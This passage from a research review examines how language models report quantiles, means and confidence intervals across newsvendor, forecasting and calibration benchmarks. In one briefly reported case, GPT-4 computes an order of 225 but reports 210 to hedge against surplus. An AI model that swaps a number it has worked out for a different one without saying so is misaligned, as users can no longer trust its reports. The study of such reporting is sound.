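Some apparent mistakes may also be formatting errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92% to 93% in the test of reasoning models but 55% in the main comparison, where it followed instructions only 63% of the time. It may have calculated many of the answers in the main comparison correctly but presented them in the wrong format.

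Finding a median means putting the numbers in order, which gets harder as the list grows. *SortBench* (2025) found that all the models it tested could sort lists in principle, but that model size mattered for longer lists. Most models made mistakes even when the list was already in order.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help with simple calculations. Phi-4 averaged 79% on Srivastava and colleagues' tasks, while a version trained to reason at length averaged 72% and wrote 16 times as much. In one example, the reasoning version used 2,891 tokens to calculate a mean, lost track of the calculation while checking it, and gave the wrong number.

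Access to a calculator or Python raised accuracy by 2 to 30 percentage points, but accuracy still collapsed as the problems got bigger. Since Python can find the median of 64 numbers exactly, the remaining errors presumably arose when the model copied the list, wrote the code or read off the result. These models are all old, and current ones probably have much lower error rates.

### The newsvendor problem

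People often want a quantile without asking for one. In the *newsvendor problem*, a seller must order stock before knowing demand, and any leftovers are worthless. Suppose each unit costs 3 francs and sells for 12. Each unit of unmet demand loses 9 francs of profit, and each leftover unit wastes 3. By the formula for unequal costs in the first section, the best order is the 0.75 quantile of demand, where 0.75 = 9/(9 + 3) is called the *critical ratio*. If demand is uniform between 0 and 300, the best order is 225, although the mean demand is 150. If each unit costs 9 francs instead, the critical ratio is 0.25 and the best order is 75.

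A typical prompt gives the prices and the distribution of demand but doesn't mention quantiles. The model has to turn the costs of a shortage and a leftover into a ratio, find the matching quantile of demand, and order that amount. A wrong order doesn't show which step failed.

Schweitzer and Cachon found in 2000 that people order too little when the profit margin is high and too much when it is low. Researchers call this the pull-to-centre effect because the orders lie between the best order and mean demand.

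In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave the problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. They used the two margins above and three demand distributions: uniform from 1 to 300, a bell curve with a mean of 150.5 and a standard deviation of about 50, and a lognormal distribution. Each model placed orders for 15 rounds and learned the actual demand and its profit after each round. The researchers repeated every condition ten times with different demands. The table shows the average orders when the prompt did not include the formula for the best order.

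| Demand | Margin | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | High | 225 | 182 | 176 | 148 |
| Uniform | Low | 75 | 175 | 169 | 158 |
| Bell curve | High | 184 | 181 | 170 | 154 |
| Bell curve | Low | 117 | 176 | 158 | 154 |
| Lognormal | High | 165 | 168 | 166 | 145 |
| Lognormal | Low | 135 | 164 | 139 | 147 |

The models hardly responded to the margin. Under uniform demand, the best order falls by 150 units when the margin changes from high to low, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o each cut their average order by only 7. In Schweitzer and Cachon's experiment, people cut theirs by 43. LLaMA-8B ordered slightly more at the low margin than at the high one.

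Liu and colleagues describe this as the same pull towards the centre that people show. That fits the high-margin orders of GPT-4 and GPT-4o under uniform demand, but not their low-margin orders. A pull from the correct low-margin order of 75 towards the mean of 150 would give an order between the two, but the models' average low-margin orders were between 158 and 175, above the mean.

This difference affects profit. If demand is uniform from 0 to 300, the expected profit from ordering q units at the low margin is 3q − q²/50. The best order earns 112.5 francs on average, an order of 150 breaks even, and an order of 175 loses 87.5. Errors at the high margin cost much less, since an order of 182 earns about 96% of the maximum.

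The orders also can't show which statistic the models were drawn to, because the mean, the median and the midpoint of the range are all about 150 for both uniform demand and the bell curve. A model that follows past demands will also tend to place orders averaging about 150, because those demands average about 150. In one uniform-demand condition, GPT-4o always moved its next order towards the latest demand after its largest misses, while people usually left theirs unchanged. The prompt stated the distribution, so the latest demand had no bearing on the next one.

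### The lognormal exception

GPT-4 and GPT-4o ordered almost exactly the best amount when demand was lognormal and the margin was high. Liu and colleagues infer that the bias depends on the skewness of demand, but there are good reasons to doubt this.

First, the distribution was barely skewed. The best orders of 165 and 135 are its 75th and 25th percentiles. A lognormal distribution with those quartiles has a median of about 149 and a mean of about 151. These are so close that nobody could tell from the orders whether a model was using the mean or the median, as with the narrow building-job example earlier.

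Second, both best orders are within about 16 units of the mean, so a model that ignored the margin and always ordered a little over 150 would look nearly optimal. GPT-4 fits that description, ordering 168 units at the high margin and 164 at the low one. GPT-4o did respond to the margin. Its two orders differed by 27 units, close to the ideal difference of 30.

Even GPT-4o's result is hard to interpret, because the prompt didn't contain enough information to calculate the best order. It described demand as right-skewed and similar to lognormal, with an approximate mean and a range, but many distributions with different quartiles fit that description. Liu and colleagues later supplied the general formula for the best order, but not the function needed to apply it. The models' responses mentioned the missing function, and the researchers left those results out of their analysis.

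### Profit and cost framings

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wording of the goal changes the order a model places. The goal was to maximise expected profit in one version of the prompt and, in the other, to minimise the expected shortfall from the profit the model could have made if it had known demand in advance.

Both versions have the same best answer. If a unit costs c and sells for r, a seller who knew that demand would be d would order d units and earn (r − c)d. The shortfall from ordering q units instead is

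- (r − c)(d − q) if demand exceeds the order,
- c(q − d) if it doesn't.

Dividing this by r gives the pinball loss for the critical ratio, which is the loss that a quantile minimises. The cost version is therefore a direct request to minimise that loss, although it does not contain the word "quantile".

Zhao and colleagues summarise the orders with an anchoring factor, which is 0 for the best order, 1 for an order equal to mean demand, and above 1 for an order on the opposite side of the mean from the best order. They don't state the demand distribution, so the last column of the table converts the factors into orders for the example with uniform demand from 0 to 300 and a critical ratio of 0.75.

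| Model | Anchoring factor | Equivalent order (best is 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | about 0 | 225 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.405 | 195 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.70 (profit), 0.74 (cost) | 173, 170 |
| GPT-4o | 1 and 0.925 | 150, 156 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.375 | 122 |

The framing made little difference. Zhao and colleagues expected it to change how the models handled risk, because an earlier study found that GPT tended to choose certain outcomes in problems about gains and risky ones in problems about losses. They found no such reversal. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the change in wording made a difference of about 3 units in the example.

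A prompt that encouraged slow, deliberate thinking had a much larger effect. It reduced Qwen's factor to about 0.25 in both versions, which is equivalent to raising the order from about 170 to about 206. Qwen could therefore get much closer to the right quantile than it did by default, even without new information about demand.

The size of the bias also varies between experiments on nominally the same model. GPT-4o's average order in Liu and colleagues' high-margin uniform condition corresponds to an anchoring factor of 0.66, compared with 0.925 to 1 in Zhao and colleagues' study. The two studies also disagree about demand chasing, though they measured it differently. Liu and colleagues counted the direction of each change in orders and found more demand chasing in models than in people. Zhao and colleagues measured the correlation between orders and the previous demand and found less. Some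 conclusions in *AIM-Bench* are also inconsistent. It lists GPT-4.1 among the models that overcame the bias, and later among those with substantial bias.

### Deriving a quantile and reporting one

A seller who asks for the 75th percentile of demand has already worked out which percentile the costs call for. A model that orders 176 units instead of 225 may have failed to work this out, or it may have identified the right percentile but failed to calculate or report its value. Only the second failure would be evidence that models misreport quantiles that users ask for.

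Neither study asked for a percentile by name, but Liu and colleagues came close to doing so in two further experiments. They told the models that the best order q satisfies F(q) = (p − c)/p, where F(q) is the probability that demand is at most q, p is the selling price and c is the unit cost. For uniform demand they also supplied the formula for F, so the models only had to put in the numbers and solve for q.

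They report order sizes only for the second of these experiments, in which demand ranged from 901 to 1,200. The higher range was meant to make every possible order profitable, so that fear of a loss could not explain a cautious answer. The table shows the results for uniform demand, which had a mean of about 1,050.

| Margin | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,125 | 1,112 | 1,126 | 1,002 |
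| Low | 975 | 980 | 976 | 1,001 |

With the formula, GPT-4o came within about a unit of the best order. It had missed by 49 units at the high margin and 94 at the low margin without it. The higher demand range may account for some of the improvement, but GPT-4o could clearly calculate and report a quantile of a stated distribution. Its earlier errors probably came from failing to derive the quantile from the costs.

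GPT-4 improved almost as much, with its errors falling from 43 and 100 units to 13 and 5. According to the paper's abstract, the biases must come from the models' architecture because they persist when the prompt gives the formula. But most or all of the error disappeared, so this argument is weak for GPT-4 and wrong for GPT-4o.

In some of its remaining errors, GPT-4 calculated an answer and then reported a different one. In one case it wrote that the formula gave 225 but that it would order 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. GPT-4 may have misreported a quantile it had already worked out, or it may have treated the formula as advice, since the prompt asked for an order rather than a percentile. Liu and colleagues place this example in the low-margin condition, where the formula gives 75, so either the label is wrong or GPT-4 used the wrong ratio. They don't report how often such adjustments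 happened.

LLaMA-8B made more basic mistakes. In one high-margin case it used a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.75 and multiplied it by the mean demand of 150.5, which gave 37.6. Multiplying by the mean doesn't give a quantile, even with the right ratio. Its average orders of about 1,000 in the last experiment were also well below the mean, so a pull towards mean demand can't explain them. The model may have defaulted to a round number.

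Liu and colleagues also mention work by Sivaprasad and colleagues on sampled answers that drift towards an ideal value, but didn't test whether this drift explains the orders.

A clearer experiment would use the same skewed demand distribution in two prompts, one giving the costs and the other asking for the 75th percentile by name. If a model failed only on the first, the problem would be in deriving the percentile from the costs. If it failed on both, the experimenter could check whether its answer to the second matched the mean, the median or some other statistic. A third prompt could give only past sales and ask for the 75th percentile of next month's demand. The model would then have to form its own distribution, so the right answer would no longer be known.

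### Drawing from a named distribution

Researchers can also state a distribution and ask the model for random draws from it. Across many responses, the draws should follow the stated distribution, and researchers can check whether they do.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* tested 11 models on 15 distributions, including bell curves, coin flips and distributions with long tails. Each model produced 1,000 values, either in a single response or in 1,000 separate ones. Models did better in a single response, where their earlier draws were in context. GPT-4o passed the statistical test for 6 of the 15 distributions in a single response, the best result of any model, but for none in separate responses. The middle-ranked model passed for only one distribution in a single response.

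The study also measured the Wasserstein distance between the draws and the target. For a single quantity, this is the average gap between a quantile calculated from the model's draws and the same quantile of the target. If the target is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model that wrote 0 every time would have a distance of 0.80. With draws made in separate responses, GPT-4o's distance was 0.27 and GPT-5.2's was 0.57. Qwen3-32B and Llama-4-Scout had distances of 0.82 and 0.83, so their draws were no closer to the bell curve than writing 0 every time would have been.

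The coin flips followed a similar pattern. When the prompt asked for a 1 with probability 0.7, six of the 11 models had a distance of 0.31 or 0.32. A model that always wrote 1 would have a distance of about 0.3, so these six models probably gave something close to the mode when asked for a random draw.

*Flipping Against All Odds* is the source of the earlier finding that Llama-3.1-70B recognised biased coins better than it imitated them. The researchers used code to simulate 100 flips for each of 11 coins, with probabilities of a 1 from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They paired each set of flips with each of the 11 probabilities and asked Llama-3.1-70B whether the flips came from a coin with that probability. The model was good at rejecting the wrong coins, and made small errors on the right ones when the flips were unrepresentative. When it judged flips it had generated itself, it recognised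 the intended coin much less often, except for the coins that always gave the same result.

A model can do the recognition task by counting the 1s and comparing their share with the stated probability, which amounts to calculating a mean from supplied data. With 100 flips, the share is usually within 0.1 of the true probability, so most of the wrong coins are easy to rule out. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models recognise the quantiles of more complicated distributions.

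The wording of the request also affected the draws. Across 101 probabilities from 0 to 1, the share of 1s that Llama-3.1-70B produced differed from the requested probability by 0.25 on average when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1. The average error fell to 0.12 when the prompt also gave the probability of the other outcome, which added no information about the coin. The best wording differed between models, and reasoning before the answer didn't consistently help.

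Verbalized rejection sampling produced better draws by turning the task into a series of judgements. Ordinary code flips one coin, and the model decides which flips to keep so that they match the results of a different coin. For example, to imitate a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.7 using fair flips, the model should keep every 1 and three sevenths of the 0s. Llama-3.1-70B's average error across four wordings fell from 0.20 to 0.06, even though the model still had to choose at random which 0s to keep.

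## Changing the requested statistic or confidence level

Nobody can look up the right answer when a model reports its own uncertainty, but an experimenter can keep the question fixed, change the requested statistic or confidence level, and check whether the answer changes by the right amount. Suppose a model's belief about the building job is the lognormal distribution from the first section, with median 100 days and log standard deviation 1. If the model reports this belief faithfully, its 80% interval will run from 28 to 360 days, its 90% interval from 19 to 518, and its 99% interval from 8 to 1,314.

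A model with a wrong belief should also widen its interval when asked for a higher confidence level. Model B, whose log standard deviation is only 0.53, should answer 42 to 239 days at 90% and 26 to 392 days at 99%. If jobs follow the wider distribution, those intervals will contain 62% and 83% of the actual durations. Coverage is too low at both levels, but it rises by 21 points. If the model ignored the requested level and gave the same interval both times, coverage wouldn't rise.

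### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues ran this kind of comparison in 2025 with FermiEval, a set of 1,000 estimation questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania or how many pounds of ants there are on Earth. The answer key gives only the nearest power of ten, which is 10^13 for the pennies and 10^11 for the ants. The researchers used half of the questions to fit a conformal correction, which widens intervals according to past errors, and the other half to test the models.

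The main models, all now old, were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model. (The paper calls the Grok model Grok-3-mini in its text and Grok 4 Fast in its results.) They gave confidence intervals at the 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% levels. On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time, and coverage hardly changed with the requested level. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained 63% of answers at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

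Epstein and colleagues also graded the intervals with the *Winkler score*, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the true value falls outside the interval. For an interval at level 1 − α, the penalty is 2/α times the distance from the true value to the nearer bound. The score equals 2/α times the combined pinball loss of the two bounds, so the best answer is the pair of quantiles at α/2 and 1 − α/2.

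An interval that misses the true value by one power of ten adds 20 points to the score at 90% confidence and 200 points at 99%. GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 27.9 at 90% to 237.6 at 99%, a factor of 8.5. The score would rise by roughly this much if the model gave nearly the same intervals at both levels, because the penalty grows tenfold.

### The truncated-distribution hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a full distribution for the answer but uses only a slice of it in any one response. They call this a "perception tunnel". In their theory, the slice holds the same share of the probability, β, each time, but its position varies at random between responses. They suggest that the model gets the slice's quantiles right but reports them as quantiles of the whole distribution.

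Suppose β = 0.65 in the building job example and the request is for a 90% interval. In one response, the slice might run from the 10th to the 75th percentile (28 to 196 days). The model cuts 5% of the slice's probability from each end and reports 33 to 178 days. That interval holds 0.9 × 0.65 = 58.5% of the full distribution's probability. In general, an interval requested at level 1 − α holds β(1 − α), so coverage approaches β as the requested level approaches 100%.

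The table compares this prediction with that of a faithful model whose belief is too narrow, using Model B as the example.

| Requested level | Narrow belief, faithful report | Slice holding 65% | GPT-4o-mini, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 59% | 63% |
| 95% | 70% | 62% | 59% |
| 99% | 83% | 64% | 64% |

With 500 test questions, each observed figure has a standard error of about 2 points. The slice hypothesis fits fairly well, but a bell curve that is merely too narrow misses by 19 points at the 99% confidence level.

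Under the hypothesis, the interval should also change when a user repeats the question. For the building job at 90%, the lower bound should vary between 16 and 74 days and the upper bound between 135 and 633, and the two should rise and fall together. Epstein and colleagues prove that a user could then recover the full interval from the repeated answers. The lower bound always falls between the 3.25th and 38.25th percentiles of the whole distribution, with every percentile in that range equally likely. The 5th percentile is 5% of the way along that range, since 3.25 + 0.05 × 35 = 5. The 5th percentile of many lower bounds is therefore the correct lower bound, and the same method works for any β. Epstein and colleagues don't report testing this on a model.

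If the hypothesis is right, each interval faithfully reports the slice but not the whole distribution. Epstein and colleagues argue that the whole distribution should count. Otherwise, one could defend any narrow interval by saying that the model's belief happened to be narrow in that response. They also connect the slice to the narrowing that written reasoning causes.

### Other explanations for the flat line

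Coverage can't distinguish the slice hypothesis from the possibility that the model is badly wrong on some questions. Suppose a model gives perfectly calibrated intervals on 65% of the questions, but its intervals always miss on the rest, perhaps because it mixed up units. Its coverage would be 0.65 times the requested level, as the slice hypothesis predicts.

GPT-4o-mini's scores make this plausible. Its Winkler score at 99% implies that when an interval missed, it missed by about three powers of ten on average. A few enormous errors could account for much of that average, since the benchmark allows answers up to 10^100. Repeating the questions would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model with a fixed misunderstanding should give similar bounds every time.

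Rounding may also partly explain why the line is flat. The prompt required both bounds to be whole powers of ten. If a model's belief about the exponent is a bell curve centred on 6 with standard deviation 0.5, its 90% interval is 5.2 to 6.8 and its 99% interval is 4.7 to 7.3. Both round to 5 and 7. So a model that reports its beliefs faithfully could give the same interval at every confidence level. Rounding doesn't explain why so many correct answers fell outside the intervals, though.

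The prompt also limited each response to 256 tokens, which left little room to work out how the tails differ between 95% and 99%. The models may simply have written plausible ranges that depended little on the percentage.

### Intervals from token probabilities

Epstein and colleagues also built intervals from token probabilities. They asked GPT-4o-mini for a single exponent, took the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens, and collected the most probable exponents until their combined probability passed the requested confidence level. They could do this only for GPT-4o-mini because the other companies' interfaces didn't provide enough token probabilities.

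| Requested level | Coverage of stated intervals | Coverage from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

If the token probabilities are the model's belief, this comparison separates a wrong belief from an unfaithful report. At 90%, the stated intervals fell 27 points short. The wrong belief would account for 5 of those points and the unfaithful report for the other 22. At 99%, the belief would account for 9 points and the report for 26.

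That condition is doubtful, for the reasons Wagner and Abend give. The two prompts also differed in other ways. The interval prompt invited brief reasoning, and the other prompt asked only for a number, so reasoning may have caused some of the narrowing.

At 90%, the token-based intervals covered far more answers than the stated ones but had a worse Winkler score (33.3 against 27.9), so they were probably much wider. At 99%, they had a better score than the stated ones (191.0 against 237.6).

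### QuantSightBench

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer models on forecasting in *QuantSightBench*. They generated 1,000 questions from news articles, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. One question was how large the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply would be, and the answer was 117.6 million ounces. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier articles and gave a median and the lower and upper bounds of a 90% interval.

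None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%. Most models covered over 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but under 65% of answers above 100,000. They adjusted somewhat for difficulty, giving relatively wider intervals on questions where their midpoints were further off.

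We can't tell from low coverage alone whether a model misreported its belief or held a wrong one, as with Models A and B in the first section. For example, DeepSeek's 61.5% coverage is almost exactly what Model B would get by reporting its belief faithfully.

Qin and Andriushchenko also varied the requested confidence level for GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model received a short background text and gave intervals at 80%, 90% and 95%. The intervals widened as the level rose, unlike GPT-4o-mini's in FermiEval. But coverage was below the target at every level, and the gap grew with the target.

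The gap grew as the requested level rose, whereas a belief with the right shape but too little spread would make it shrink. If such a model's 90% intervals covered 75% of the answers, its 80% intervals would cover 63% and its 95% intervals 83%, giving gaps of 17, 15 and 12 points at 80%, 90% and 95%. So either the models widened their intervals less than their beliefs called for, or their beliefs were wrong in some other way. An example of the second would be a model that misunderstood a fifth of the questions and gave perfect intervals on the others. It would cover 64%, 72% and 76% at the same three levels, with gaps of 16, 18 and 19 points.

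Comparing a model's interval widths with each other would test faithful reporting more directly than comparing them with outcomes. If the model's belief is lognormal, its 95% interval should be 1.53 times as wide as its 80% interval on a log scale, whether or not the belief is right. A different ratio would mean either that the belief has another shape or that the model isn't reporting it faithfully.

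GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 scored better at higher confidence levels on Qin and Andriushchenko's logarithmic version of the Winkler score. This is odd, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster normally scores worse at higher levels, where the penalty for a miss is larger.

### Ranges without a stated level

Removing the confidence level from the prompt lowered coverage from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. With 1,000 questions, drops of about 7 points are too large to be noise, so the models did use the stated level.

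The lower coverage isn't an error in itself, because a request for a range with no confidence level has no correct coverage, just as a request for "a forecast" has no correct statistic. Models often give ranges unprompted, without stating a level. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for Montreal's population in 2027, it gave 4.76 million and a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. A reader can't tell whether that range is meant to contain the true value 50% or 90% of the time.

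Changing the reasoning effort had a similar effect in some models, although the request stayed the same. Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% with low effort to 73% with high effort, but GPT-5.1's peaked at 78% with medium effort and fell to 76% with high. We can't tell from coverage alone whether more reasoning changes the model's belief or how it turns that belief into an interval.

### Five weighted estimates instead of one

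A researcher can also ask for several values and then summarize them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared single answers with lists of five estimates, in which the model gave each estimate a weight for how likely it was. The researcher's program then calculated the weighted mean.

One question describes a keen birdwatcher and asks how likely it is that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted mean is 1.925% and their weighted median is 2%, so the choice of summary makes little difference here.

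The main study, from autumn 2026, tested six model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, for well-known biases such as anchoring and hindsight. Only one of the 45 preregistered tests found an effect clearly above the size that Jhang had set as worth attention. In that test, gpt-oss-120b was told that an event had happened and should have given it a probability of 100%, but its error was 10.7 percentage points larger with five estimates than with one. For Sonnet 5.5, the error was 4.2 points smaller with five.

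A follow-up separated asking for weights from applying them. Four other models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6) worked on probability problems with exact answers. Some problems required updating a probability on new evidence, and others combining the rates of two groups. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Prompt | Updating problems | Group problems |
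|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| One answer with a short calculation | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for weights raised the error by 2.75 points on the updating problems and by 2.05 on the group problems. It also widened the gap between answers to positively and negatively worded versions of the same problem by 3.88 points. But when Jhang ignored the weights in these lists, the three results changed by less than 0.07 points. So almost all of the extra error came from the estimates that the models wrote when they also had to supply weights, rather than from the averaging.

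A researcher who compared only the weighted and unweighted averages of the same lists would have concluded that weights were harmless. The same risk applies to quantiles, because a median requested with four other percentiles may differ from a median requested alone.

The weights were sometimes informative. On development questions in the main study, applying them reduced the error on updating problems in all six configurations. Sonnet 5.5's error was 0.88 points with the weights and 5.89 without them. That would happen if the model put most of the weight on the right answer and filled the rest of the list with alternatives.

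These problems also had exact answers, so once a model had worked one out, there was no reason for it to list five different numbers. Asking for a list may do less damage when the quantity is uncertain. The samples were small, with 12 updating scenarios and 8 pairs of group problems per model. Weighted lists reduced the error on group problems by an average of 5.76 points compared with a single answer, but most of that came from a 31.5-point drop in Gemma's error.

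### Quantiles in the wrong order

A higher requested percentile should never produce a lower answer. If a model gives 320 days as its 80th percentile and 300 as its 90th, these answers imply an 80% chance of finishing within 320 days but a 90% chance of finishing within 300, which no distribution allows. Statisticians call this *quantile crossing*, and it also affects conventional methods that estimate each quantile separately. According to *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025), it can affect more than 80% of cases when the data are complicated and there are many quantiles.

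An order violation shows that the answers can't all be faithful reports of one distribution, and detecting it doesn't require knowing the outcome. GPT-4o-mini must have produced some violations in FermiEval, because its coverage fell from 63% with 90% intervals to 59% with 95% intervals. That could not have happened if every 95% interval had contained the 90% interval for the same question. On about 4% of the questions or more, the true answer was inside the 90% interval but outside the 95% one.

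Asking for all the quantiles in one response makes it easier for a model to keep them in order, because the earlier numbers are in its context when it writes the later ones. Merrill, Lee and Karger requested five quantiles together in *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026). Models can still get the order wrong. Jhang asked five models for a first estimate and then five more in ascending order, and the five were in order in only 92.6% of the 350 responses. Those were candidate estimates, not percentiles, so the figure is a rough guide.

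Language models also give different values when asked for several at once. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) asked models to fill in missing values from sparse data, either one at a time or all together. The joint answers were more consistent with each other but less faithful to the data, because each new value depended on the ones before it. They also responded less to a warning in the prompt that the data allowed more than one answer. Consistent quantiles are therefore weaker evidence of a stable belief when they come from one response than when they come from separate conversations.

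*A calibration benchmark for LLM beliefs*, a small independent test from 2026, used separate conversations for this reason. It asked six OpenAI and Anthropic models for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the sizes of bird genera, families and orders. A genus can't be larger than the family that contains it, so each of its percentiles should be no higher than the same percentile for the family. Some models gave inconsistent answers, but 54 questions per model were too few to rank the best ones.

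The usual repair for crossing is to sort the values, which reduces the total pinball loss whatever the outcome. Swapping two crossed quantiles lowers it by the difference between their levels times the difference between their values, which for the building job is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The improvement can be tiny in practice. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to output quantiles of Airbnb prices, and sorting them reduced the average percentage error only from 26.55 to 26.35. Sorting also hides the contradiction, so an experimenter who wants to study faithfulness should count the crossings before sorting.

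### Asking for the mean, the median and the mode

No published experiment appears to have asked a language model separately for the mean, median and mode of the same uncertain, skewed quantity. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether models report the statistic a user names.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) came fairly close to testing the effect of changing the requested statistic. They asked models to describe their uncertainty about 178 figures, such as the average funding of a particular group of companies. One prompt asked for the parameters of a distribution, and another asked for five percentiles. For GPT-4o and o4-mini, the choice of prompt made no consequential difference to accuracy or calibration, but that doesn't show that both prompts produced the same distribution for each figure. The prompts also removed ambiguity about which statistic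 was meant, because the first gave the formulas for the mean, median and mode of a lognormal distribution, and the second described the median as "your best estimate of the true value".

The best template for the missing test is an experiment with people. Kröger and Pierrot, in *Comparison of different question formats eliciting point predictions*, showed participants a known distribution and asked four groups different questions about random draws from it. One group guessed the next draw. A second gave a single guess that should be as close as possible to the next six draws. A third predicted the mean of the next six draws, and a fourth predicted their median.

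Most guesses in the first two groups were close to the mode. Participants who had to give the mean or the median moved towards it, and those who were better with numbers or had more experience did so more precisely. *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?* (Kröger and Pierrot, 2019) also reports that almost 60% of people's forecasts relied on a value such as the mean or the mode, while only 5% relied on a percentile.

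A version for language models should test each wording of the request at each level of skewness. The prompts would ask for a best guess, the most likely value, the median, the mean or the 75th percentile, each in a separate conversation and repeated many times. The distributions stated in the prompts would all have a median of 100 days but different log standard deviations, σ. The table shows the answers to look for.

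| Statistic reported | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 94 | 78 | 37 |
| Median | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean | 103 | 113 | 165 |
| 75th percentile | 118 | 140 | 196 |

Tests need several levels of skewness because a single answer can have more than one explanation. A model that answers 165 at σ = 1 may have reported the mean, or it may have reported the median and added 65% for safety. At σ = 0.25, a model that reports the mean would answer 103, while one that adds 65% to the median would still answer 165. The logarithm of the answer divided by the median is σ²/2 for the mean, −σ² for the mode and 0.674σ for the 75th percentile. For a fixed percentage margin, it is the same at every σ.

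The design should also include left-skewed quantities. Suppose the same building job has a deadline 1,000 days away, and the prompt asks how many days early the job will finish. The median is now 900, the mean 835 and the mode 963. A model that reports means would answer below the median, but one that inflates every number would answer above it.

A second set of prompts would replace the stated distributions with real unknown quantities. The researcher would then have to estimate the model's belief, either by requesting percentiles in separate conversations or by sampling repeatedly, as Piskorz and colleagues did. If a model gives 100 days as its median and 360 as its 90th percentile, and its belief is roughly lognormal, it should give about 165 as its mean and 37 as its most likely value. If it gives 100 for the median, mean and most likely value, its answer does not depend on which of these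 it was asked for. If it passes with stated distributions but fails here, misinterpretation of the terms is probably not the cause.

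## Whether stakes and values shift the reported number

The consequences of a wrong answer may affect the number a model writes, even when the request names the statistic. If a late building job would leave a hospital without an operating theatre, a model asked for the median might write 150 days instead of 100 because an underestimate seems dangerous. It might also write 80 because everyone hopes for a short job. Experiments have found some evidence for each tendency but no consistent shift towards caution, and hardly any of them asked for a statistic such as a median.

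People's judgements of probability depend on the stakes. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) cites a 1990 study by Weber and Hilton, who found that the perceived severity of an event affects how people translate a phrase such as "likely" into a number.

### The ideal test

The ideal test changes only the consequences of an error and keeps the evidence and the requested statistic the same. In the building example, the prompts would contain the same facts about the job and the same request for the median, but different consequences for an error.

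| Costs stated in the prompt | Faithful median | Best number to plan around |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Underestimates cost three times as much | 100 | 196 |
| Overestimates cost three times as much | 100 | 51 |

A faithful model with a stable belief writes 100 every time. If the answer changes, there are three possible explanations. The model's belief may have shifted, and it now expects a longer job. Its belief may be the same but its report different, for example because it adds a safety margin before writing the number. Or it may have made a decision, giving the number to plan around instead of the median the user asked for. In that case its answers should follow the last column, which comes from the formula for unequal costs in the first section.

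The costs must not give the forecaster any information about how long the job will take. A client who writes a heavy penalty for lateness into the contract may expect delays, and the penalty may also make the builder hurry. A sensible forecaster could change the median for either reason.

Each version of the question also needs its own conversation, because an earlier estimate can shift a later one. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave a model identical medical data with different earlier estimates of the patient's risk. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points.

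### Probabilities requested with costs in the prompt

No one appears to have published this test on a model's medians, means or quantiles. Two papers on medical diagnosis describe similar tests, but on probabilities.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from *prize independence*, the principle in decision theory that beliefs about an event should not depend on what is at stake. The study tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each of four areas: heart disease, diabetes, fever and infant crying. One prompt asked for the probability of a condition, and another added that the answer would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the addition changed the answers about as much as repeating the plain prompt did. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed substantially more.

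Squared error is a weak test of caution because it penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, and the answer with the lowest expected penalty is the model's own probability estimate. Even a model that shifts its answers when errors in one direction are penalized less would have no incentive to shift them under squared error.

In the second paper, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) listed unequal costs for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred diagnosis, then asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. The table shows root mean squared differences in percentage points.

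| Model | Repeats of the plain prompt | Plain prompt against prompts with costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11 | 14 |
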